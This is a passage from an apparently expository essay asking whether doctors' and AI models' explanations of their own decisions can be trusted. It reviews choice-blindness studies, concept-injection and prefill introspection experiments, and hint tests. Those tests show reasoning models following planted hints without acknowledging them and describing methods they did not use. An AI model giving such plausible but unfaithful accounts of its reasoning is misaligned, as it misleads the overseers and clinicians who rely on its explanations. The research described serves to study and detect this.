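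Thinking aloud can still work with doctors. Backlund, Skånér and colleagues (2004), in *The role of guidelines and the patient's life-style*, had 20 Swedish GPs talk through six real cholesterol cases as a computer showed the details screen by screen. The recordings often made it clear why a doctor had departed from the guidelines. One declined to prescribe for a patient with diabetes, wanting her first to control the diabetes better and to lose weight or exercise more. Half of the GPs also rated their willingness to prescribe as they went along, and these ratings closely matched what they were saying. This suggests that what they said followed the direction of their decisions, but it is weaker evidence that each reason they mentioned had an effect.

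In CSR, the interviewer asks about one particular visit, which Ericsson and Simon would prefer to asking how the doctor usually works. But the interview may take place weeks later, and many of the questions are about why the doctor did something.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

To test whether a listener can tell when people are constructing their reasons, Swedish researchers asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they used a card trick to swap the photographs, then asked participants to explain their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. In the first experiment, published in 2005, participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. The researchers call this failure "choice blindness".

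Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, then compared the explanations people gave for real and swapped choices. Eighty people each judged 15 pairs, with four seconds to look at each, and explained six of their choices, three of which had been swapped. After removing the swaps that people had noticed and some unusable recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. They counted hedges such as "I think", pauses, laughter, nouns, and positive and negative adjectives, among many other features.

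The two sets of explanations were nearly indistinguishable. People explaining a swapped face did not hesitate more or sound less certain. Some participants had given short answers, and others, with encouragement, had talked for up to a minute. In the longer answers only, explanations of real choices contained slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives. Neither difference appeared in the recordings from the 2005 experiment. The researchers made more than 50 comparisons, so they should expect two or three to pass the usual statistical test by chance.

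The explanations of real choices may still have come from memory, since an invented account can sound like a remembered one. The task was also unusually easy to get wrong, because participants chose between strangers' faces in four seconds and could then describe whatever was attractive about the face in front of them. A doctor is much more likely to notice if the chart shows the wrong operation. But examiners tend to trust fluent, detailed and confident answers, and in this experiment those qualities did not indicate whether the person had actually made the choice they were explaining.

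### What doctors say they weigh

The most relevant medical study, *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995), compares what doctors say about their prescribing with a statistical analysis of it. Thirty-five GPs in and around Plymouth, England, each assessed 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol on a portable computer. The screen listed 13 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure, smoking and family history of heart disease. The GP clicked on a line from 0% to 100% to show how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug.

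The researchers generated the facts at random, so that smokers, for instance, were not systematically older or heavier than the other patients. This allowed them to separate the effects of the facts using multiple regression, which finds the set of weights that best reproduces a doctor's ratings:

rating = a + b₁ × cholesterol + b₂ × blood pressure + … + b₁₃ × personality

Each *b* is the weight of one fact, on a common scale where 0 means the fact has no influence and 1 or −1 means it decides everything. Together, the weights make up the doctor's tacit policy. The stated policy consists of the doctor's own answers. Right after the last patient, the researchers asked each doctor in which direction each fact had influenced the decision, and how strongly on a scale from 0 to 10.

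The table compares the two for nine of the facts. Thirty-four doctors gave usable interviews and 33 gave usable ratings. "Measurable" means the weight was statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Fact and direction | Doctors who said so (of 34) | Measurable effect (of 33) | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol: more likely to prescribe | 34 | 31 | 0.38 |
| Patient keen on treatment: more likely | 27 | 16 | 0.17 |
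| Diabetes: more likely | 28 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Signs of diseased arteries: more likely | 28 | 6 | 0.09 |
| Family history of heart disease: more likely | 31 | 7 | 0.06 |
| High blood pressure: more likely | 27 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Male: more likely | 25 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Overweight: less likely | 21 | 8 | −0.07 |
| Smoker: less likely | 19 | 11 | −0.09 |

The doctors accurately reported how cholesterol affected their decisions and were fairly accurate about diabetes. The largest gap was for family history, which 31 doctors said had favoured treatment but which measurably did so for seven. Doctors were usually right when they said they had ignored a fact, and most of their errors were in saying they had used one when they had not.

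Evans and colleagues think that the doctors knew all these risk factors were relevant but found 13 facts too many to weigh at once. Nisbett and Wilson had already suggested another explanation for this kind of result, which is that professionals learn how much each fact ought to count and so could state reasonable weights before seeing any patients. To test whether doctors have any further insight into their own decisions, a researcher would have to ask for their weights in advance, or ask what weights a typical colleague uses, and check whether the doctors' reports about themselves are more accurate than those answers. The Plymouth study did not include this comparison.

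The answers about smokers suggest that the doctors were not just repeating what textbooks say, because some reported a policy that many of their colleagues would have criticised. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, yet 19 doctors said it made them less likely to prescribe, and 11 measurably behaved that way. Some said the drug would be wasted on a smoker, some hoped to bargain with it, and others didn't see why they should help people who wouldn't help themselves.

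### How far the Plymouth result can be pushed

The count of seven doctors for family history sounds more damning than it is. With 130 cases per doctor, the test could easily miss a small influence. When the facts are nearly uncorrelated, the standard error of each weight is roughly

√((1 − R²) / (n − k − 1))

where *n* is the number of cases, *k* is the number of facts, and R² is the share of the variation in the doctor's ratings that the facts explain. If R² were 0.5, an assumed but reasonable figure, the standard error would be √(0.5/116), or 0.066. A weight would then need to reach about 0.13 to count as significant. A doctor who really gave family history a weight of 0.10 would fail the test about two times in three.

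On the same assumption, if all 33 doctors had given family history a true weight of 0.06, only about five would have passed the test. Seven passed, so the result is compatible with every doctor having used family history a little. The regression could also understate the influence of family history on a doctor who considered it only when the cholesterol level was borderline, because the formula only adds up the separate effects.

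Even allowing for these objections, the doctors' ratings of how much each fact influenced them don't match its weight in their decisions. Their median rating was 7 out of 10 for family history and 9 for cholesterol, but family history's average weight was about a sixth of cholesterol's. Diabetes also had a median rating of 7, but its average weight was more than twice that of family history. The two scales aren't equivalent, so the exact ratios don't mean much. The safest conclusion is that the doctors greatly overstated how much some facts had mattered. It is less certain how many doctors had ignored those facts altogether.

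The patients were also imaginary, and a doctor clicking through 130 screens may settle into a cruder routine than they would use in the surgery, so the weights may be a poor guide to how these GPs treated real people. This is less of a problem for the comparison with their stated policies, since the researchers asked about the cases on the screen immediately afterwards. But the doctors had to sum up 130 decisions in one set of numbers, which Ericsson and Simon would consider a poor way to use memory. They might have described a single case more accurately.

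A Swedish study, *Factors influencing GPs' decisions on the treatment of hypercholesterolaemic patients* (2000), is more favourable, describing doctors' insight into their own strategies as good. In the study, 38 GPs from the Stockholm area judged written descriptions of real patients, which varied in eight facts. Most of the doctors used only two or three of these facts, and one in four gave no weight to existing heart disease, although the guidelines recommended drugs for every patient who had it. The doctors' good insight may be partly due to the shorter list, because eight facts are easier to keep track of than 13 and leave less room to claim too many. The Swedish result is a reason not to treat the Plymouth doctors as typical of the profession.

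### Better results from everyday choices

The strongest recent evidence in favour of self-report comes from outside medicine. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with 1,144 Americans. In the first three, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. A table described each option by nine features, such as home size or plot quality. Afterwards, participants said how much they had cared about each feature, and the researchers compared their answers with the weights that best fitted their choices.

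The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second, and 0.57 for films. Part of this accuracy came from people whose strategy was easy to describe. About half of those choosing homes had relied on a single feature, and most of them could say which. Without the people who relied on a single feature, the averages fell only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Participants were worse at describing how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified the whole method, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

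Morris and colleagues also compared participants with outside observers, as Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. Other researchers now apply this kind of test to language models. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and tried to work out the weights, with a cash bonus for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so people seemed to know something about their decisions that an outsider couldn't recover from the choices. Some of this may have been earlier knowledge of their own tastes rather than a memory of deciding, though people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

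The result surprised specialists in decision science. When the researchers described the homes task to 147 of them, their average prediction for the correlation was 0.44, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

The conditions, however, made it easier for participants to know their own reasons. The table listed every feature that could matter, and participants had been told to pay attention to how they were choosing. Nobody asked them whether the order of the homes on the screen mattered, the equivalent of the stocking question. The renters were deliberately comparing sizes, so they can be right about the importance of size even if shoppers are wrong about the effect of position.

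It is harder to explain why the Plymouth doctors did worse, since they were also comparing listed facts. The studies measured accuracy differently, which may account for some of the gap. The doctors also had more facts to keep track of and a professional standard to live up to, whereas renters have no such standard for how much a kitchen should matter. I expect that kind of standard to distort self-reports.

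### From the interview to the process

None of these studies interviewed doctors about real patients weeks after the visit, so they provide only indirect evidence for or against CSR. They suggest that doctors' answers range from weak to reasonably strong evidence of how they made their decisions. The strength of an answer as evidence depends largely on how likely the doctor would be to give the same reason if it were false.

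In the gout case, suppose the examiner initially thinks there is a 50% chance that kidney function drove the prescription. A doctor who had acted on kidney function would perhaps cite it 95% of the time, while one who hadn't, but who had reread the chart, might still cite it 60% of the time because it is such a good reason. Hearing the doctor cite it should therefore raise the examiner's estimate from 50% to only 61% (95 divided by 155).

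The closed X-ray department is different. A doctor influenced by it might admit this only half the time, but one who wasn't would rarely claim to have been, say 5% of the time. From the same starting point, the admission raises the probability that the closure influenced the doctor to 91% (50 divided by 55). All these percentages are invented.

People's denials that something affected them also need careful interpretation. The Plymouth doctors were usually right when they said a listed fact had not affected them, whereas the shoppers were wrong to deny that position had. A doctor who says "I didn't take her weight into account" is therefore more believable than one who says "It made no difference that she was my thirtieth patient of the day." The doctor could have noticed using the patient's weight, but tiredness can affect a decision without the doctor thinking about it.

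An examiner can make an accurate explanation more likely by interviewing the doctor soon after the visit, but the explanation is still fallible evidence of how the doctor reached the decision. An AI system's explanations should be held to the same standard. Rejecting them merely because they are sometimes wrong or come after the answer would be unfair, since both are true of doctors' explanations. But in the studies of homes and films, people could describe their own choices better than a well-informed outsider could, and an AI system would have to show the same ability before its explanations deserved similar trust.

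## What an AI system has to recall

CSR is more than a discussion of a document because the doctor may recall something that influenced the decision but isn't in the chart, such as the closed X-ray department. Asking a language model about its decisions has the same value only if the model has something to recall. That depends on which model the examiner questions and how much of the original text it still has.

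### The record of an AI decision

The obvious counterpart of the chart is the AI system's output, which usually gives a decision and a few reasons. An examiner should also ask for the full input, including any instructions from the developer or hospital that the user never saw.

The reasoning trace would also help, but the examiner may not be able to read it. Some providers show the whole trace, some show a summary, and some withhold it. When OpenAI launched its o1 model, a separate model wrote the summaries that users saw, so an examiner who asked o1 about a summary would have been asking about another model's paraphrase.

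If the system is an agent, there may also be a log of its actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, runs its searches and other tools, and keeps track of the task. The harness can record each search the agent ran and each file it opened, with the time. Like the record-system log in the gout case, this log shows what was opened before the decision, but not how much it affected the decision.

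The model computes its answer partly from the trace, so the trace affects the decision more directly than thinking aloud affects a person's. But not every line necessarily has such an effect. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes, small programs that read information from a model's internal values, and found that models sometimes settle on an answer and then keep writing reasoning. How often this happened varied with task difficulty. Stopping the trace early shortened the text by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy.

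### Questioning in the same session

Suppose a doctor pastes in the pneumonia note, gets a recommendation, and a minute later asks in the same conversation, "Why doxycycline?" The model still has the whole text, along with some of the numbers it computed before the recommendation. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it computes a long list of numbers at every layer, or stage, of the network. These numbers represent what the network has worked out by that point, such as that the patient probably has pneumonia. The program stores some of them in the key-value cache, and the network uses the stored values whenever it computes a new token. Values from before the recommendation can therefore still affect the reply.

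A service doesn't have to keep the cache. Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the text so far determines the state of a standard model. A service could delete the stored values overnight and recompute them the next morning from the complete conversation. If it had dropped part of the conversation, such as the reasoning trace, it couldn't fully restore them.

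This also limits what a model can have stored. Shkolnikov imagines a user who asks a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". When the user later asks for the number, the model answers "7". It is natural to assume that the model had stored 7 all along.

Playing the game many times would show why this doesn't follow. Until the last question, the program always picks the token with the highest score, so every game is identical up to that point. It picks only the final answer at random, with higher-scoring numbers more likely. One game might end in 7 and another in 3, but both were in the same state before the final answer, so neither can have held its own secret number, though the model may have favoured 7 from the start. Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" to name the mistake of treating a later report of a choice, or of a reason for it, as evidence that the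 choice or reason existed earlier.

The same thing can happen with a prescription. Suppose a model's scores give doxycycline a 60% chance and amoxicillin 40%. It will recommend amoxicillin in four conversations out of ten. If asked why, it can give a good medical reason each time, and that reason may explain why the drug scored well. But this patient got one drug rather than the other only because of the random draw, and the model's only record of the draw is the word it produced.

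### A fresh session or a later version

In a fresh session, the model has only the text the examiner shows it. If that text is the patient's note and the recommendation, the model computes new internal values from those two documents and has no access to anything else that affected the original answer.

If the hospital's hidden instructions had listed amoxicillin as out of stock, the model could cite the shortage in the original conversation, because the instruction would still be in its context. In a fresh session without the instruction, it might explain that doxycycline covers some bacteria that amoxicillin doesn't. This is true and a good reason to prescribe doxycycline, but it isn't why the model avoided amoxicillin. A doctor could remember the shortage weeks later, even if nobody had written it down.

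The model in a fresh session has an advantage over an outsider because it is the same network that made the decision. It is like a doctor who has no memory of the visit but still has the same training and habits. Such a doctor would only be guessing about what happened, but could guess well, and might guess better than a colleague would.

Some systems carry notes from one conversation to the next. The harness inserts the notes into the new conversation and the model reads them, which helps in the way a diary helps someone with amnesia.

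Questioning a later version of the model is even further from recall. Training has changed its weights, the numbers that determine how the network processes text, so even the complete original conversation will produce different internal values. Its answer is closer to that of a new doctor explaining a predecessor's notes. The examiner may not realise that the model has changed, because the product can keep the same name.

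Training can also change how a model processes its own writing. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared training stages of one open model, OLMo-3, by measuring how uncertain the model was about the next token when it read its own text and when it read text by other models. Before assistant training, there was essentially no difference. After the first stage of that training, the model was more certain about its own text, but only where the text appeared as the assistant's reply. After later stages, it was also more certain about its own text in other positions. An examiner therefore can't assume that a new version will process an old version's answers as it does its own.

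### The borrowed notes

A thought experiment clarifies the problem with fresh sessions. Suppose an examiner shows system B the case notes of system A, presents them as B's own work, and asks B why it made the decision. System B never made the decision, but it can read the notes, see which facts support the recommendation, and produce an explanation as fluent as any it would give for its own work.

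Now suppose system B had once written the same notes, word for word, for reasons of its own. The examiner could show it either copy in a fresh session, and the input would be the same. So would the explanation, apart from random variation. System B's answer therefore couldn't reveal which system had written the notes or which of the two processes had produced them. If the explanation happened to fit system B's original decision, that would be because the same network tends to treat the same case in the same way, not because system B remembered the decision.

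Two systems rarely write the same words, so a model might recognise that borrowed notes aren't its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify text that someone else had inserted into their side of a conversation. When the insertion went against its usual preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 identified it in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the type of insertion, and it never disowned text it had written. Asking in a more helpful way raised the rate to as much as 95% for one type.

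Much of a model's ability to recognise its own writing seems to depend on clues in the text. Differences in style and even leftover formatting marks affected the answers. In records of programming work, some models were more likely to claim authorship if the work had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything in that test, including most of its own successful work. Recognising its own text is a real skill for a model, but it is different from remembering what it was thinking when it wrote the text.

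Once a model accepts that an answer is its own, that belief can affect how it treats the answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model tended to stick with an earlier answer that it could see. This tendency almost disappeared when the researchers said the answer came from a different model. System B would probably defend the borrowed notes more firmly if the examiner called them its own.

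The closest thing to a direct test is an AI version of the choice blindness experiments. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 15 models choose the better of two responses and explain their choice, then calmly told them, with the original exchange still in view, that they had preferred the other one. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials, and some of their replies defended the response they had just criticised.

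Wu then repeated the test with the models at first giving only their choice, without reasons. Four models became significantly easier to fool. DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of the false statements to 51.7%. Wu concludes that such models had been checking the claim against their earlier words rather than monitoring themselves. This fits the results, although six models remained almost impossible to fool even with only their choice to refer to. People in Wu's study did worse, missing 91% of swaps, but they couldn't look back at what they had chosen.

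### Words put in a model's mouth

The models could have produced all of these results by reading the text. To show recall, researchers have to keep the text the same, change what the model has stored, and check whether its answer changes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this with Claude models at Anthropic, the company that develops them.

Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but he filled in the model's reply himself with a random word, such as "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Models usually answered that it was an accident. A reader could have reached the same answer, since "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence.

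He then altered the model's internal values so that it would seem to have had bread in mind. To find the pattern for a word, he recorded the values at one layer just before the model replied to "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words:

v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

Here *h* is the list of internal values. While the model processed the original sentence, he added the pattern to its values at that layer:

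new h = h + s × v(bread)

The number *s* sets the strength of the change. The words in the conversation stayed the same, including the unexpected "bread", but the values from before that word now contained a trace of it.

With this change, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind. In one example, the model began to defend the connection, then called its own explanation bizarre and went back to saying the word was a mistake.

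Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words and measured how often the model called the word an accident. For Claude Opus 4.1, adding the pattern for the matching word lowered this rate significantly. To check whether any interference would do the same, he compared this with adding the pattern for an unrelated word. Adding the matching pattern later, while the model read the question about whether it had meant to say the word, had no similar effect, so the pattern had to be there before the word appeared. He also tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the change had impaired its reading of the text.

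The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and many of the other models showed it more weakly. It appeared only when he altered layers within a limited range, and it peaked slightly past the middle of the network.

This is good evidence that a model's answer about its earlier output can depend on stored values, including something like an earlier intention, and not only on the text in its context. It is much weaker evidence that the model can explain itself. The model had never planned to say "bread", so its new answer was false, and it easily invented a plausible explanation.

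### How often models can report their earlier states

In another experiment, Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" into their internal values and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

A correct report was therefore strong evidence of an injection, but the lack of a correct report was only weak evidence against one. If the chance of an injection starts at 50%, it falls to 44% (0.4 divided by 0.9) when the model gives no correct report.

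Some failures were obvious to the reader. After an injection of the concept "ocean", the model denied noticing anything in one reply and then added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections could make the concept dominate the whole reply or turn the reply into nonsense. The model did far worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey simply asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept.

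Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed. He used only a few wordings for each experiment, and injection creates a situation that never occurs in training or ordinary use. The injected patterns may also have represented more than the single word he intended. The models are no longer current, and newer ones may well do better, since the most capable models he tested did best.

Critics have questioned what the models were detecting. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that changed only the prompt, for example by telling the model it was obsessed with a certain topic. Two open models that had reproduced Lindsey's result often classified these trials as injections too. They couldn't tell the two apart even when given a separate option for prompt changes, so they may have noticed only that something was odd. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*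 (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) likewise found that models could detect an injection without reliably identifying the injected concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

These objections apply less to the "bread" experiment, where the result depended on which word Lindsey injected and when. Lindsey suggests that a fairly simple check of whether the word fitted the earlier values could explain this result. Such a check would still be useful to an interviewer because it would be a narrow form of recall, even if the model had no general ability to observe its own workings.

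Asvin G. and Lindsey found more direct evidence of such a check in an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. In one task, they asked it to think of a food and write about it, then report whether somebody else had supplied the start of its answer. In some trials they had supplied an opening about haggis, and the model usually detected this. They then replaced the stored values for the user's request with values from a request to describe haggis. On all five topics they tested this way, the model largely stopped reporting that somebody else had supplied the opening. The swap had this effect even when they made it after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. This suggests that the model consults the stored values when it is asked, which is close to what recall means for a person.

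The wording of the question can decide whether any of this reaches the reply. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into another open model's stored values for an earlier exchange, removed the interference, and then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The probability of "yes" was 0.3%. When the prompt included a document on how earlier internal values can affect later answers, the probability rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. In a larger model from another developer, the same document made the answers less accurate. A model's denial may therefore depend more on how the examiner asked than on what the model had stored.

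### When an answer could be recall

Language models seem to have some access to the processes that generate their outputs, since in experiments, changing a model's stored values can change what it reports about an earlier answer. The view in *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) that models lack this access therefore looks too strong as a general rule. It is still a sensible starting assumption for most explanations, because the experiments tested simple facts, such as whether a word was intended, and not the reasons behind a medical decision.

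An answer could be recall if the examiner gives the original model the complete original text and asks about something the network computed before it gave its original answer. Even then, the model may be working out a reason from the text instead of using its stored values. Testing this requires changing those values and seeing whether the answer changes, which few examiners can do. "Had you settled on doxycycline before you started writing?" is a better candidate for recall than "Why doxycycline?" because it is closer to the questions that models have sometimes answered from stored values.

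If the model has only part of the original text, it can't recall what the missing part contributed, and a later version of the model can't recall the decision at all. In either case, the answer is an interpretation. It may still be correct, and it can show that the model has the relevant medical knowledge and that the decision was defensible. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest using such explanations as arguments for people to evaluate and as material for later audits. But to find out whether a drug shortage affected the recommendation, an examiner would have to check the original instructions for any mention of it.

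## Convincing explanations and faithful explanations

An explanation can convince people without accurately describing how a decision was made. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. In a case interview, a plausible answer can be good evidence of knowledge and justification, but conclusions about the reasoning process require a faithful answer.

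Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a system with a separate component that writes the explanations. Developers train this component on explanations written by people, so it learns what a good explanation looks like. This training doesn't guarantee that its explanations match how the rest of the system reached its decision.

An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. Suppose a model reads three solved cases, all treated with doxycycline, and then recommends doxycycline for a fourth patient, who has a migraine. It explains, "The last three answers were doxycycline." If that pattern caused the recommendation, the explanation is faithful. No doctor would find it convincing, but the hospital would learn from it what was wrong with the system.

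Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a reasonable explanation, and believes the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction.

They also argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People who rate the quality of an explanation are rating its plausibility, since anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation wouldn't need it. Knowing the correct answer doesn't help either, because a model can explain a wrong answer faithfully. This is a problem for case interviews, which rely on an expert to judge the explanation.

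Choosing a better expert doesn't solve the problem. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated three models' replies to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The laypeople rated the models about equally, while the doctors saw clear differences. As Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, how plausible an explanation seems depends on the listener's expertise. A doctor will catch medical errors that a patient would miss, but an explanation can be medically correct and still not be the model's reason for its answer.

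Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a system's explanations are for a particular task or kind of input, and whether that is good enough for the purpose. They don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic can always find a case where it doesn't match that process.

### Hints that models follow without mentioning

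One way to test faithfulness is to plant an influence and see whether the explanation mentions it. The tester then knows about an influence that the explanation may leave out, as the stocking researchers knew that position mattered when the shoppers did not. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early demonstration with language models. In one version, the models were given worked examples in which the correct option was always the first. They became more likely to choose the first option on the next question, and they justified it with reasoning that did not mention the pattern.

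In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models that write a reasoning trace before answering. They added hints to questions, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the metadata. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 39%.

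The scoring needs care, because a model that ignores a hint has no reason to mention it. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly without help, and every hint suggests a wrong answer. The score is

acknowledgement rate = (switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning attributes to the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

Suppose a model gets 200 questions right, then switches to the wrong answer suggested by a hint on 50 of them, and credits the hint in 20 of those. Its rate of crediting the hint is 20/50, or 40%, because the other 150 questions don't count. The questions in *CRoS* are also open-ended, so a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

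Later results are better but vary widely with the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models, whose developers publish the weights. With another model as the judge, the pooled acknowledgement rate across five types of hint was about 70%. The rate was 79.4% for hints that involved using information unethically, 77.7% for hints about how the answer would be graded, 69.9% for hints in metadata, 53.9% for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, and 35.5% for hints that invited it to stay consistent.

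Models' explanations mentioned hints that involved breaking a rule fairly often, but mentioned social pressure much less often. The researchers had expected obvious hints to be acknowledged more often than subtle ones. The low rate for social pressure is unfortunate for medicine, where the most common hint is probably a senior colleague's opinion in the referral letter.

These percentages are imprecise and can depend as much on what a researcher counts as an acknowledgement as on the model. When the researchers scored the same kind of traces with a second method, the acknowledgement rate for agreeing with people rose from 53.9% to 97.3%.

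Afolabi and colleagues tested three commercial models, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. Without hints, the models answered between 86% and 92% of the questions correctly. When the researchers added a hint naming a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", the models chose that option between 74% and 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of these trials, while the other two models' almost never did.

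This was a blunt test, because a user who tells a model which answer is correct is close to giving an instruction, which the model could reasonably follow. The researchers also searched the explanations for set phrases, which could miss a subtle acknowledgement. But explanations from two of the models contained almost no acknowledgements, which is hard to attribute to the search method alone. A doctor reading those explanations would have seen a medical argument for a wrong answer and no sign of where the answer came from.

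The researchers gave the models worked examples whose correct answer was always B. This had almost no effect, and the models wrongly chose B on the next question at most 2% of the time. A similar pattern, used by Turpin and colleagues, had influenced earlier models.

Models can also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which leading models sometimes answered "Yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", and gave reasoning to support each answer. The two arguments can't both be sound, and something other than the comparison probably produced at least one of the answers.

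### A sum that the model explained wrongly

In the hint experiments, the explanation leaves something out. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives an example that is more troubling because the explanation describes a method the model did not use. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku internally added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated that the sum was in the low nineties. Another part worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit had to be 5. Together, these gave 95.

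When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. That method gives 95, so the explanation shows that the model knows how to add and that its answer is right, but the network had added the numbers in a different way.

This is probably because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and it developed its own method of adding because that method helped it predict the right digits. The same could easily happen with a diagnosis, since medical textbooks are full of good explanations for a model to imitate.

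A short sum is prone to this kind of mismatch because the model can do it without writing anything down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs to write it out to get the answer. A drug calculation with several intermediate results is more likely to depend on the written steps than recognising a familiar rash is.

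### What silence about a hint shows

Some researchers think hint experiments make models look worse than they are. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a written explanation will always leave things out because it has to compress an enormous computation into a few sentences. An explanation that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without being false.

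The researchers first reproduced the usual result. With three fairly small open models, at least 80% of the reasoning traces behind hinted answers did not mention the hint. They then replaced each of those traces with three dots and checked whether the answer changed, which would show that the text had mattered. In many settings, the answer changed for more than 20% of the traces, and in one setting it changed for 60%. They also trained the model to forget a single step of the reasoning in these traces and checked whether its answer changed. For one model, at least half of the traces they could test this way contained a step that mattered.

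A trace can help produce an answer and still omit the hint that prompted the reasoning. Suppose a referral letter mentions that a consultant suspects gout, and the model, without mentioning the letter, writes at length about the patient's red, swollen toe and answers "gout". The letter may have led the model to dwell on the toe, and what it wrote about the toe may then have led to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one thing's effect passes through another, and found that some of a hint's effect passed through traces that never mentioned it.

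They also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated 128 answers to each question and kept the *n* that followed the hint. If *c* of these mention it, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen answers does so is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model came close to 0.9 with 16 attempts. For hints in metadata or visual markings, extra attempts barely helped.

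The figure of 0.9 can make the explanations look more faithful than they are. If a model mentions the hint in a share *p* of its answers to a question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is roughly 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶. That chance reaches 0.9 when *p* is only 13%, so 87% of the explanations could omit the hint. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but a doctor usually reads only one explanation.

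Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving something out doesn't by itself prove an explanation unfaithful. But the distinction may not matter much to an examiner. An explanation that omits the consultant's opinion doesn't help someone find out whether that opinion drove the diagnosis, even if everything in the explanation is true.

### Removing the cited reasons one at a time

Hint experiments test whether a model mentions a cause that researchers already know about. A removal test checks whether the reasons given in an explanation affected the answer. The clearest medical example of a removal test is in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026). The study gave 150 medical examination questions to six models: GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5, and two medical models, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B. None is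 among the strongest models of late 2026.

For each question, the model answered and cited five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept's explicit mention from the question and asked again, and repeated this for each of the five. Their Causal Faithfulness Score is

CFS = (cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) / (all cited concepts)

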